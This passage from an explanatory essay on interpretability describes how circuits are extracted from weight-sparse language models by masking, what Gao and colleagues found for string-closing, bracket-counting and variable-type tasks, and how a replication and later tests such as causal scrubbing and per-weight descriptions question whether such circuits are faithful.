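where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over the training data. A node with an open gate works as usual. A node with a closed gate stays at its average whatever the input, which is mean ablation. Suppose a node has the value 2 after a double quote, −2 after a single quote, and 0 on average. Freezing it at 0 destroys the information about the quote. A node that always has the value 5 can go at no cost, because it never carried any information. The rest of the model therefore doesn't vanish when the circuit runs alone, but supplies a fixed set of constants.

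The averages come from Python code in general. If they came from the task's own examples, the constants would give the circuit any fact those examples share, such as that the text is currently inside a string. Each gate also has the same setting for all prompts and tokens, so the search can't use a different circuit for each example.

To train the gates, Gao and colleagues use a step function with a surrogate slope, the method that kept switching connections on and off in the earlier four-weight example. Each node has a score between −1 and 1, and its gate is open when the score is above zero. With the model's weights held fixed, training adjusts the scores to minimise

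$$L_{\text{task}}+c\,k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $c$ is the price of each. The search starts from a price of 0.0001, at which a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by at least 0.0001 nats.

The result depends heavily on the size penalty, the learning rate, the starting scores and several other settings, so an automatic tuner runs the whole procedure 256 times for each combination of model and task, in 32 rounds of eight. The first rounds generally produce poor circuits, and the last rounds produce much better ones. Because a more thorough search might find a smaller circuit, the reported size is an upper limit on the smallest possible size.

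After each run, a binary search finds the number of nodes at which the circuit's loss is exactly 0.15. This is sometimes far from the number at the end of training. Guessing between two tokens gives a loss of 0.69, and a circuit that always gave the correct token a probability of 86 per cent would have a loss of 0.15.

Before measuring this loss, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the circuit's output scores, because pruned models are often badly calibrated. For example, if the correct token's score is always 0.5 above the other's, its probability is 62 per cent and the loss is 0.47, far above the target. Multiplying the scores by four widens the lead to 2, which raises the probability to 88 per cent and lowers the loss to 0.13. A circuit that favours the correct token only slightly, but reliably, can therefore pass as complete. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the adjustment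 is justified in general.

Simpler and older methods brought no improvement. Choosing nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance gave much larger circuits at every target loss, and hard-concrete gates did no better than the step function.

### What other researchers mask, and what they put in its place

Cao, Sanh and Rush learned a mask on a finished language model before Gao and colleagues did. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), they tested whether BERT, a dense language model, had learned grammar. The usual test trains a small classifier on the model's activations, but the classifier may learn the grammar itself. Cao and colleagues instead used hard-concrete gates to look for a part of BERT that could already do the task. They could mask weights, neurons or layers, and they set whatever they removed to zero. They trained only the gates and a final output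 layer.

A mask can also learn a task by itself, so Cao and colleagues repeated the search on models with random weights. In a test of sentence structure, subnetworks of the trained model scored 86.9 per cent, compared with 54.3 per cent for subnetworks of a model in which everything except the word embeddings was randomised. For labelling parts of speech, the scores were 93.4 and 87.5 per cent. The sentence-structure mask clearly depended on something BERT had learned beyond its word embeddings, while the embeddings, the search and the output layer could together account for most of the parts-of-speech score.

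Gao and colleagues describe their pruning as similar to this method, but say that the circuits it finds in dense models are too large to interpret directly.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the gates on the links between components, so that two components can both remain in the circuit without a connection between them. Their components are much coarser, mostly whole attention heads and MLP layers. When a gate $z$ closes the link from component $j$ to component $i$, the receiving component gets the signal from a slightly altered prompt:

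$$z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j.$$

Here $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the real prompt and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the altered one, which might be the same sentence with a different name. The search also differs from Gao and colleagues' in that it rewards a circuit for giving the same probabilities as the full model, including where the model is wrong, rather than for getting the task right.

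| | Cao and colleagues | Bhaskar and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the gates control | Weights, neurons or layers | Links between heads and layers | Neurons and channels |
| What replaces a removed part | Zero | Its value on an altered prompt | Its average over the training data |
| What the circuit has to do | The task, with a new output layer | Match the full model's output | The task, with rescaled output |

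The replacement value affects which parts the search can find. Suppose the task is to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair call the variable `current`. A path that copies the name `current` has the same activations on both prompts. If the replacement activations come from the altered prompt, removing this path changes nothing and the search discards it, even though the model can't do the task without it. Replacing the path's activations with their average over all Python code erases the name, so the loss goes up. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores by using activations from the paired prompt, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying to read.

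Edge pruning works on far larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, on logical expressions made of "not", "and", "or", "True" and "False". One circuit kept 1,041 of 3.87 million edges and answered 79.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 82.0 per cent for the full model. They still found the circuit hard to interpret. An edge in a sparse model is a single weight between two numbers, but an edge in this circuit can carry the entire output of a head or layer, so the list of 1,041 edges shows where information goes but very little about what it is.

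Gao and colleagues would also prefer to prune edges, but they prune nodes because the computation is simpler. They then count every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes as an edge. A dense circuit therefore has more edges than a sparse one with the same number of nodes, which makes it harder to compare the two by edge count.

### Twenty choices in Python

In the main experiment, the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code in each of 20 hand-written tasks. The prompts come in pairs with opposite answers. The model can solve some tasks from a nearby keyword, such as the `for` or `while` that began a loop. For others, it must keep track of something over a longer stretch, such as which variable comes next when the code swaps two of them. In one task, it guesses from a file's name whether the program will read the file or write to it.

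Gao and colleagues extracted circuits for each task from a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, then took the geometric mean of each model's edge counts across tasks. They repeated this for a range of target losses. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at every target. Gao and colleagues could make the circuits as accurate as they wanted by allowing more edges.

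A circuit that can do a task alone may still be a backup that the full model hardly uses. Gao and colleagues therefore reversed the test, freezing only the circuit's nodes at their average values. This severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. But *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* presents evidence that circuits found this way can differ from the model's own computation.

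The 16-fold difference also doesn't give the absolute size of the sparse circuits. In the plot that compares sparse models of different sizes, the average circuit has on the order of a thousand edges. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, so the paper's small diagrams are not typical.

### Closing a string

The simplest of the three circuits closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For example, a model that has read `print("cat` has to choose between `")` and `')`. The text so far has three tokens: `print`, `("` and `cat`. Each of the two possible endings is also a single token.

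The embedding of the token `("` produces a signal in a residual channel for double quotes. Single quotes have their own channel. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these two channels and write to two new ones. The first new channel is a quote detector, which is positive after either kind of quotation mark. The second is a type classifier, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes.

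At `cat`, an attention head in layer 10 retrieves the answer. An attention head multiplies the current token's query by the key of that token and of each earlier one. These products determine how much attention each token receives, and the head adds up the tokens' values in those proportions. In this circuit, the key comes from the quote detector and the value from the type classifier. The query is a positive constant, so the tokens with the largest keys get the most attention.

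With invented numbers, suppose the product of query and key is 6 at `("` and 0 at the other two tokens. The share of attention on `("` is

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6+e^0+e^0}=\frac{403.4}{405.4}=0.995,$$

so the head copies almost exactly the type classifier's value from `("` to the position of `cat`. It writes the result to a fifth residual channel, which favours `")` if the string began with a double quote and `')` if it began with a single one. In `print('cat`, the quote detector and the pattern of attention would be the same. Only the sign of the copied value would change.

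The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The MLP layer's six nodes are two channel reads, two neurons and two channel writes. The head's six nodes are two channel reads, the query, the key, the value and one channel write. Six edges run into or out of the neurons. The other three run from the quote detector to the key, from the type classifier to the value, and from the value to the fifth channel. The query has no edge because it doesn't depend on the input.

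Gao and colleagues checked this last claim by fixing the query at a constant over all the training data, which raised the loss by 0.000026 nats. Setting the query to zero raised it by 0.000147. A constant query therefore keeps most of the benefit, but losing the other 18 per cent or so suggests that the query varies usefully somewhere in ordinary Python.

They also looked at what the nodes do outside the task. Throughout the training data, the channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They say they picked this example because it was so clean, and that some other nodes in the circuit don't have one consistent meaning. They are confident in the mechanism for the string-closing examples.

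### Counting brackets, and two ways to fool the count

In another task, the model has to close a Python list. A flat list such as `[5, 3, 11` needs one closing bracket, and the last row of a nested list needs two, so the model has to determine the current nesting depth.

The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels. In layer 2, an attention head adds these channels together into a value that is active at every opening bracket. The head's query is close to zero, so its products with the keys are all close to zero and every token receives the same attention. The head therefore outputs the average of the value over the whole text:

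$$d\;\propto\;\frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

A residual channel stores the nesting depth $d$. In layer 4, a second head thresholds this depth. It uses the depth as its query and has a strong attention sink, so when the depth is low, almost all the attention goes to the sink and the head outputs almost nothing. When the depth is high, the head writes a positive signal that makes the model predict `]]`.

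This way of counting is peculiar because the result depends on the length of the text as well as on the brackets. To illustrate with invented numbers, let $d$ be the fraction of tokens that are opening brackets, and let the share of attention that goes to tokens other than the sink be $1/(1+e^{15-100d})$.

| Text before the prediction | Opening brackets | Tokens | $d$ | Attention escaping the sink | Prediction |
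|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.7% | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 99.3% | `]]`, correct |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | 99.3% | `]]`, wrong |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.7% | `]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then found them in the model. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment above a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets, because the average includes comments even though Python ignores them. When they lengthened nested lists to as many as about 70 elements, the probability of the correct ending fell until the model preferred a single bracket. The depth channel's activation fell in step with that probability. This happened in the full, unpruned model.

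These predictions are better evidence than the low task loss, because the search for the circuit never involved such inputs. Someone who knew only that the model usually closes lists correctly would have had no reason to expect the comment to cause a mistake. The same account implies other mistakes. For example, the model might mistake a flat list at the start of a file for a nested one, because so few tokens dilute its one bracket.

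The later version of the paper adds that dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't specific to sparse models. The shared weakness may mean that the dense models take an average too, which would support the hope of using sparse models to learn about dense ones. But any signal from the opening brackets that weakens with distance could cause similar failures. Tracing the mechanism in a dense model would show whether it takes an average.

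Gao and colleagues also had to edit this circuit more than the string circuit to give a clean account of it. In the full model, a head in layer 3 does essentially the same computation as the layer 2 head and adds to the same depth channel. They removed its contribution and scaled up the layer 2 head's contribution to compensate. They treated the signal to predict `]]` similarly so they could leave out the final MLP layer.

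Rescaling is powerful, but the researchers warn that it can hide superposition, because two nodes may look redundant on one task while one of them also does something else. To check, they replaced the layer 3 signal with a multiple of the layer 2 signal, plus a constant, over all the training data. The loss rose by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 when they set the signal to zero. The same check on the final MLP layer gave increases of 0.000058 and 0.000269 nats. In both cases the substitute recovered about four fifths of what the part contributes, so redundancy is a reasonable but incomplete description.

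### Following a variable's type

The third circuit is only a partial success. The code sets a variable called `current` to either an empty set or an empty string and uses it again several lines later, where the model has to predict `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. This is difficult because the later `current` doesn't show the type, and the token that does, `set()` or `""`, doesn't contain the name.

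The model appears to solve this in two steps. First, a head in layer 4 copies the name `current` onto the token that shows the type where the code creates the variable, so that token carries both the name and the type. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query and finds the earlier token with a matching key. It then copies the type to the position of the later `current`, where the model can use it to choose the right ending.

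This mechanism runs through two heads with four query-key channels and three value channels. Gao and colleagues inferred it by inspecting the circuit. They "believe" it is what the model does, whereas they are "reasonably confident" of the bracket circuit and "confident" of the string circuit. They present it as an example of a computation that doesn't separate neatly into a few parts with one meaning each. According to OpenAI, such partial explanations can still predict what the model does. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* provides the weights of the model that contains both this circuit and the bracket circuit, so other researchers can check them.

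### Reading the network without choosing a task

All three explanations started from a task, so the search could discard anything that task didn't need. Ideally, a person could start from any neuron in a sparse model and follow its connections until its function was clear. To see how realistic this is, Gao and colleagues counted all the edges attached to the main parts of each circuit, including those the task doesn't use.

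| Circuit | Parts | Edges attached to them | Could someone trace it without a task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 | Probably |
| Type of a variable | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | Perhaps not |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 | Probably not |
| Parts left out of the bracket account | 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | 1,217 | – |

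The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges, so someone who didn't know the task would also have to examine the other 32 and work out that they belong to different behaviours. The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit shows 4 edges, but the circuit's six channels have 283. Including the parts that the researchers left out brings the total to 1,500.

The work grows even faster when a person has to follow the connections for more than one step. Each part of the string circuit has about ten edges, and each part of the bracket circuit has about 47. If neighbouring parts have similar numbers of edges, following the connections two steps out from one part involves about a hundred edges in the string circuit and more than two thousand in the bracket circuit. A model with very few weights overall can therefore still contain channels with so many connections that they are hard to read.

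Even with a task to guide them, the researchers spent roughly a day on each circuit. The search usually left some nodes that hardly affected the loss, and they removed these by hand. They then described each remaining node in words and tested the description by changing the node's activation. Commenting on Gao and colleagues' posted summary, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models.

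One alternative is to explain the weights one at a time over all the training data, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* attempts. A closely related abstract in the ICML 2026 programme, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, describes an automated pipeline that uses a language model to do this. A person would need far longer than a day per circuit.

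## Testing whether an explanation is true of the whole model

A small circuit that does a task well can still be a poor account of how the full model does it. The mask search from the previous section adjusts thousands of gates until a few nodes give the right answers with everything else frozen. Freezing a node removes its harmful effects as well as its useful ones, so the search can reach a low loss by freezing nodes that would interfere with the chosen ones.

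A circuit can be tiny, accurate and easy to read, yet describe something the full model never does. Suppose that after a male name, node A adds 3 to the score for "is" as the next word, and node B subtracts 3. After a female name, both stay at zero. In the full model they cancel, so the name has no effect on the score. But a search for a circuit that predicts "is" only after male names can succeed by keeping A and freezing B. Freezing B at zero gives a score of 3 after a male name and 0 after a female one. Freezing B at its average instead shifts both scores by the same amount, so the gap of 3 remains.

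An explanation is faithful if it describes what the full model does, which takes more than matching the model's answers on the test examples. The circuit with only node A is not faithful, despite its low loss.

### Masks that make random networks work

Training only a mask can raise the accuracy of a network with random weights well above chance. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze small image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained only a mask. They gave each weight a probability of staying in the network, drew a new mask at every training step and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. Without a mask, such a network classifies about 10 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, which is chance.

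| Accuracy | Random weights, learned mask | The same, with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, six-layer convolutional network | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

The rescaling multiplies a layer's remaining weights by its total number of weights divided by the number the mask keeps. If the mask keeps a quarter of them, the remaining weights become four times as large. This makes up for the signal lost with the removed weights and closes most of the gap to a trained network.

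In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues got similar results on ImageNet. They scored every frozen weight and kept the highest-scoring 30 per cent in each layer. In a wide version of ResNet-50, this left 20.6 million random weights, which classified 73.3 per cent of the photographs correctly. ResNet-34, with 21.8 million trained weights, had the same accuracy. The wide network reached 78.1 per cent when its weights were trained in the usual way.

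Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the huge number of subnetworks inside a large network. If each has a small probability $q$ of being good enough and there are $S$ of them, the probability that none is good enough is roughly

$$(1-q)^S.$$

Suppose $q$ is one in a million. Twenty weights have about a million possible masks, which leaves a 35 per cent chance that none works. With twenty-four weights there are about 17 million masks, and that chance falls below one in ten million. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, which they aren't, but it shows why a few more weights make so much difference.

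The search for a language-model circuit has less freedom, because it keeps a few dozen nodes instead of millions of weights, but it still has a lot. A model with 20,000 nodes contains more than $10^{96}$ different sets of 30 nodes, and a circuit for a task that uses ten names only has to sort those ten correctly.

Circuits found in trained models may still be real, but a low loss after a mask search is weak evidence of this by itself, because the search may have created the ability. To account for this possibility, Cao and colleagues also ran their search on randomised copies of BERT and compared the scores.

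### What a replication found inside the circuits

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* gives evidence that the problem affects sparse language models too. Drori extracted circuits for three tasks from the small story-trained models described earlier. The first task is to complete "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The second is to complete "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "him" or "her", depending on the first of the two names. The third is to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. The sparse models' circuits were mostly smaller than the dense model's and looked interpretable. Drori also compared these circuits with the full models.

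One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". About 30 nodes were enough for a loss below 0.05, which means the nonsense word got a probability of about 95 per cent out of the whole vocabulary. The real pronoun task took only about 10 nodes at a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. But the size of a 30-node circuit for a new task doesn't show whether the model uses it, unless we also know how many nodes a nonsense version would take.

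The circuit for the pronoun task also left out an important step. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token to the name and copies information about it. The circuit included the head's value nodes but no query or key nodes, so the head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still worked because those value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. A person reading it would wrongly conclude that the full model averages over the sentence instead of locating the name.

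Uniform attention isn't suspicious in itself. The bracket-counting head from the previous section has almost no query in the full model, so it does take an average there. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to look at the head's attention in the full model. Freezing nodes at their averages wouldn't necessarily prevent the mistake either, because if every token has the same key, they all get the same attention, whether that key is zero or some other constant.

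Some nodes also changed their roles when the search removed the nodes around them:

| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| A node in layer 0, pronoun after two names | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| An attention output in layer 1, same task | Shows the gender of the first name at the last token | Does not depend on the first name at the last token |
| An MLP output in layer 1, punctuation | Separates questions from other sentences | Does not separate them at the end of the sentence |

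The change in the layer 0 node may be fairly harmless. As a hypothetical example, if its value were 2 on male names and 0 on female names, removing an input that adds 2 on every name would change these values to 0 and −2. The node would then be nonzero only on female names, so its label would change from "male name" to "female name", but the two values would still differ by 2. The changes in layer 1 are more serious, because in the full model those nodes lack the information that the circuit uses them for.

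The most telling test used prompts that were not in the search. All the two-name prompts in the search paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could get the right answer either by copying the gender of the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. Only prompts with two names of the same gender can distinguish these rules.

| Prompt | Right answer | Copy the first name's gender | Reverse the second name's gender |
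|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | him | her |
| when rita was at the house, mia hugged | her | her | him |

The full model, which had 3,072 residual channels, answered 89 per cent of the opposite-gender prompts and 81 per cent of the same-gender prompts correctly, so it must rely mainly on the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the circuits from those runs gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they were using the second name.

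The full model might use both rules, with the second-name rule as a weak supplement. The model's slightly lower score on same-gender prompts would fit that. In that case, the search made a real but minor influence look like the whole mechanism. Either way, someone who ran the search once could have found a clear, accurate-looking circuit that predicted the wrong answer on a large class of ordinary sentences. The settings were the same in every run, so the explanation depended on the random seed.

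### How normalisation magnifies a small signal

Drori found one way that a few nodes can substitute for many. Removing most nodes shrinks the residual stream. The final normalisation divides the stream by its size, so it magnifies whatever remains.

Suppose ten nodes each write 0.5 to a channel that favours "she", and the whole stream has a root mean square of 10. After normalisation, the channel holds $5/10=0.5$. If the circuit keeps only one of the ten nodes, the channel receives 0.5 instead of 5. But if removing the other nodes and everything unrelated also reduces the root mean square to 1, the channel still holds $0.5/1=0.5$ after normalisation. The circuit therefore appears complete, even though it contains only a tenth of the nodes that produce the signal in the full model.

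This may also explain how a circuit can do without its attention pattern. In a seven-token prompt, a head that attends evenly to every token passes on only one seventh of the name's value. That signal is much weaker than when the head concentrates on the name, but a smaller stream can make up the difference. The rescaling in Zhou and colleagues' random networks had a similar effect, but it was deliberate.

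To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each batch, saved the numbers it divided by, and made the circuit use the same ones. In the example above, the single node's contribution would then be 0.05 instead of 0.5, so the search would have to keep more nodes. The circuits did become much larger at the same loss.

The circuits did not always become more faithful. In the model with 3,072 channels, the fixed normalisation helped circuits handle same-gender prompts. In the model with 1,024 channels, it made them worse at this, which surprised Drori. One possible reason is that fixing the normalisation stops the circuit from exaggerating a weak signal but doesn't change the prompts, which still can't be used to tell the two rules apart. Chance may also have played a part. Drori tuned the search's settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so one lucky or unlucky choice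 could have affected every run.

Gao and colleagues' procedure rescales the output scores, which leaves a similar loophole. Even if the normalisation inside the model were fixed, this rescaling could still magnify a weak but reliable signal.

### How far the criticism reaches

Drori used different models and tasks from Gao and colleagues, so the replication did not test the circuits they published. It also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori chose zeros early on because they usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuits for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post reported that averages generally gave smaller circuits than zeros in other experiments, so the effect of the choice probably depends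 on the model.

The main objections to using averages are that an average can put the model in a state that never occurs in real text and may affect the loss unpredictably. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural states should harm performance much more often than they help, so the method is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

That reply is convincing for a circuit chosen in advance, but less so for one found by search. If only one mask in a billion benefits from an unnatural state, a random mask almost certainly won't, but an optimiser minimising loss can find the one that does. The nonsense task suggests that such masks are not hard to find, at least when masked values are set to zero.

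The other evidence for the circuits is that freezing only their nodes badly damages the full model's performance. This rules out a circuit that the model doesn't use at all, but it can't show that the explanation is complete. The pronoun circuit omits the mechanism that finds the name, but its value nodes probably matter in the full model too, so freezing them would still do damage.

Drori also tried to measure completeness directly, by removing each node from the full model and listing the 20 whose removal did the most harm. None of the circuits contained many of these nodes. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no apparent meaning. They may only keep the stream in its usual range, much as a constant would. If so, an explanation loses little by leaving them out, and Drori therefore doubts that this is the right measure.

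According to Drori, the results show a flaw in the extraction method and provide little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. That is fair, but it is hard to judge sparse training without relying on the extraction method, because the main evidence that sparse models are easier to read is that their extracted circuits are about 16 times smaller than those of dense models. A faithful method would shrink that ratio if it added a hundred nodes to every circuit, but increase it if it enlarged dense circuits by a larger factor than sparse ones. Nobody will know which happens until someone repeats the comparison with a better extraction method, as Drori recommends.

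A related problem has appeared with cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network that imitates a model's MLP layers using a small number of active features, each of which can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested one on a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs. The usual penalties for using many features can encourage this, because the shortcut is sparser than the true circuit. Making an explanation as small as possible can therefore make it less accurate, even without a mask search.

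### Checks that would catch an invented circuit

The example of nodes A and B shows what different tests can detect. Suppose one training text in ten has a male name in the relevant place, so that B's average is −0.3. The circuit keeps A, and the tests differ only in what they do to B.

| What happens to B | Score for "is" after a male name | After a female name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the full model) | 0 | 0 |
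| Set to zero | 3 | 0 |
| Set to its average | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| Takes its value from a random training text | 3 in nine cases of ten, otherwise 0 | 0 in nine cases of ten, otherwise −3 |
| Stays on or goes to zero at random | 3 or 0, equally often | 0 |
| An optimiser decides, to make the loss as high as possible | 0 | 0 |

Taking values from random texts is part of causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which activations can be swapped without changing the model's behaviour. The test makes those swaps and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. As Gao and colleagues describe it, an irrelevant node should be able to take any value it has in the training data, and two values with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable. If a channel records only that a string began with a double quote,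 its value from one double-quoted string should work equally well in another.

Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, even the requirement about irrelevant nodes was much harder to meet than the mean ablation test. Interchanging values with the same meaning worked for some tasks but not for others. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but may be too strict.

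The last two rows of the table come from a commenter on Drori's post who had seen similar problems when pruning other kinds of graph. If a researcher removes every node outside the circuit, the search can choose which effects to cancel. If some of those nodes might stay on, the circuit has to work whichever ones do. In the strict version, an optimiser tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of them to leave on. Without limits, it could break a faithful circuit by assembling random noise, so the commenter suggests making it use the same choice for a whole batch of prompts. This test would also remove the need to fix the normalisation, because the circuit could no longer depend on the stream being small.

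Together with the tests in the replication, these proposals give a checklist for anyone who extracts a circuit with a mask:

| Check | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same search on a nonsense task or a model with random weights | A search powerful enough to create the behaviour | Shows that the search is unreliable, not which circuit is wrong |
| Repeat the search with many random seeds | An explanation that depends on chance | Every seed may find the same wrong circuit |
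| Compare each node's activations and each head's attention in the circuit and the full model | Changed roles and missing steps | Takes time, and small differences may not matter |
| Use the full model's normalisation, and avoid rescaling the output | A few nodes standing in for many | Gave mixed results on new prompts |
| Remove the circuit from the full model | A circuit the model doesn't use | Misses incomplete explanations |
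| Leave random or adversarially chosen outside nodes switched on | Circuits that work only because the rest is off | An unrestricted adversary can break faithful circuits |
| Exchange activations, as in causal scrubbing | Nodes with a wrong or incomplete description | May reject useful approximations |
| Try new kinds of prompt on which rival explanations disagree | The wrong rule | Someone has to think of the rival |

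On new prompts, the circuit should match the full model's answers, including its mistakes. The bracket-counting explanation correctly predicted mistakes that the full model made, though only on two kinds of unusual input.

Testing more opposite-gender prompts would not have revealed the problem with the two-name task, because both rules work on all of them. A designer who thinks of the second rule can include same-gender prompts in the search, but for more complicated behaviour, the alternative rules may be hard to list.

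### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid invented circuits is to test individual weights instead of extracting a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove a single weight, leave everything else in place, and check on which inputs the model's predictions change. Because only one weight is missing, there is no combination of removed parts for a search to exploit.

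A program first finds the places in a body of text where removing the weight changes the predictions most. It passes each place to a language model with up to eight tokens on either side. The language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters, such as when the current token is `import` or `from`.

To score a description $f$, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measure the loss with the weight in place everywhere, $L_0$, and with the weight removed everywhere, $L_\varnothing$. They then restore the weight only where the description holds, which gives $L_f$, and only where it doesn't hold, which gives $L_{\neg f}$:

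$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight works only in the described places. Inverse is the share that returns when it works only everywhere else. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The final score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75.

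One weight in Gao and colleagues' sparse model matters at the tokens `import` and `from`. Removing it changes the loss by 0.00042 nats. Its description has a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of 0. The table is based on the assumption that removing the weight increases the loss from 2.34, the model's loss on public Python code. It also includes two invented descriptions for comparison.

| Description | Loss, weight restored there | Loss, weight restored elsewhere | Recovery | Inverse | Score |
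|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `import` or `from` | 2.34000 | 2.34042 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| First word of a line | 2.34010 | 2.34032 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| `import` only | 2.34017 | 2.34025 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The explanation "first word of a line" narrowly passes, although it describes this weight less accurately. "`import` only" fails because it misses too many of the places where the weight matters.

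A description that is true of every token would get a perfect score and explain nothing, so the method rejects any that apply to more than half of the text. This limit is generous, because a description that covers half the tokens and three quarters of the effect passes, even though the weight's average effect is only three times as large on those tokens as on the rest. A random set of tokens can't pass, because even one covering half of the text would recover only about half of the effect.

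Choosing the best of 100 descriptions is also a search, and it can select a description that fits the text only by chance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each chosen description on text the language model had not seen. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, uses ten separate samples and counts a weight only if its average score is high enough and clearly above what noise could produce.

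| Model | On the text used to write the descriptions | On one new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small public dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All the figures are shares of the nonzero weights in a sample from the MLP layers. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because both learned from the same stories. On one new sample, the sparse model had about twice as many interpretable weights as the dense one. By the robust measure, it had about six times as many. In the sparse models, 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between weights. In Pythia, only 47 per cent did, so about half of the variation depended on the choice of text.

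Part of the gap may arise because a dense network spreads its computation over many more connections, so removing one weight hardly changes the loss, and such a small effect is hard to describe reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ordering among weights with effects of similar size, which suggests that small effects aren't the whole explanation. But the dense models had very few weights with large effects, and the Pythia sample had none. A low score for a dense weight therefore doesn't show that the weight has no clear purpose.

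The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models, which matches none of the rates in its main table. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the related ICML abstract, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which agrees with the results on one new sample. The robust rates are the best to use because they depend least on a lucky choice of text.

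In the sparse models, 85 to 90 per cent of the surviving weights have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation, but they count the zeros as explained. In a model with 99 per cent zeros, if 15 per cent of the surviving weights have a robust description, counting the zeros raises the rate to 99.15 per cent.

The method probably misses some weights that have a clear role, because its descriptions are simple rules about nearby tokens and can't easily express "inside a string that began twenty tokens ago" or "this phrase refers to a person". One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the description could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight earlier tokens. Replacing the language model that writes the descriptions changed the rates by as much as 30 percentage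 points but didn't change the order of the four models, so the order is better established than any of the rates.

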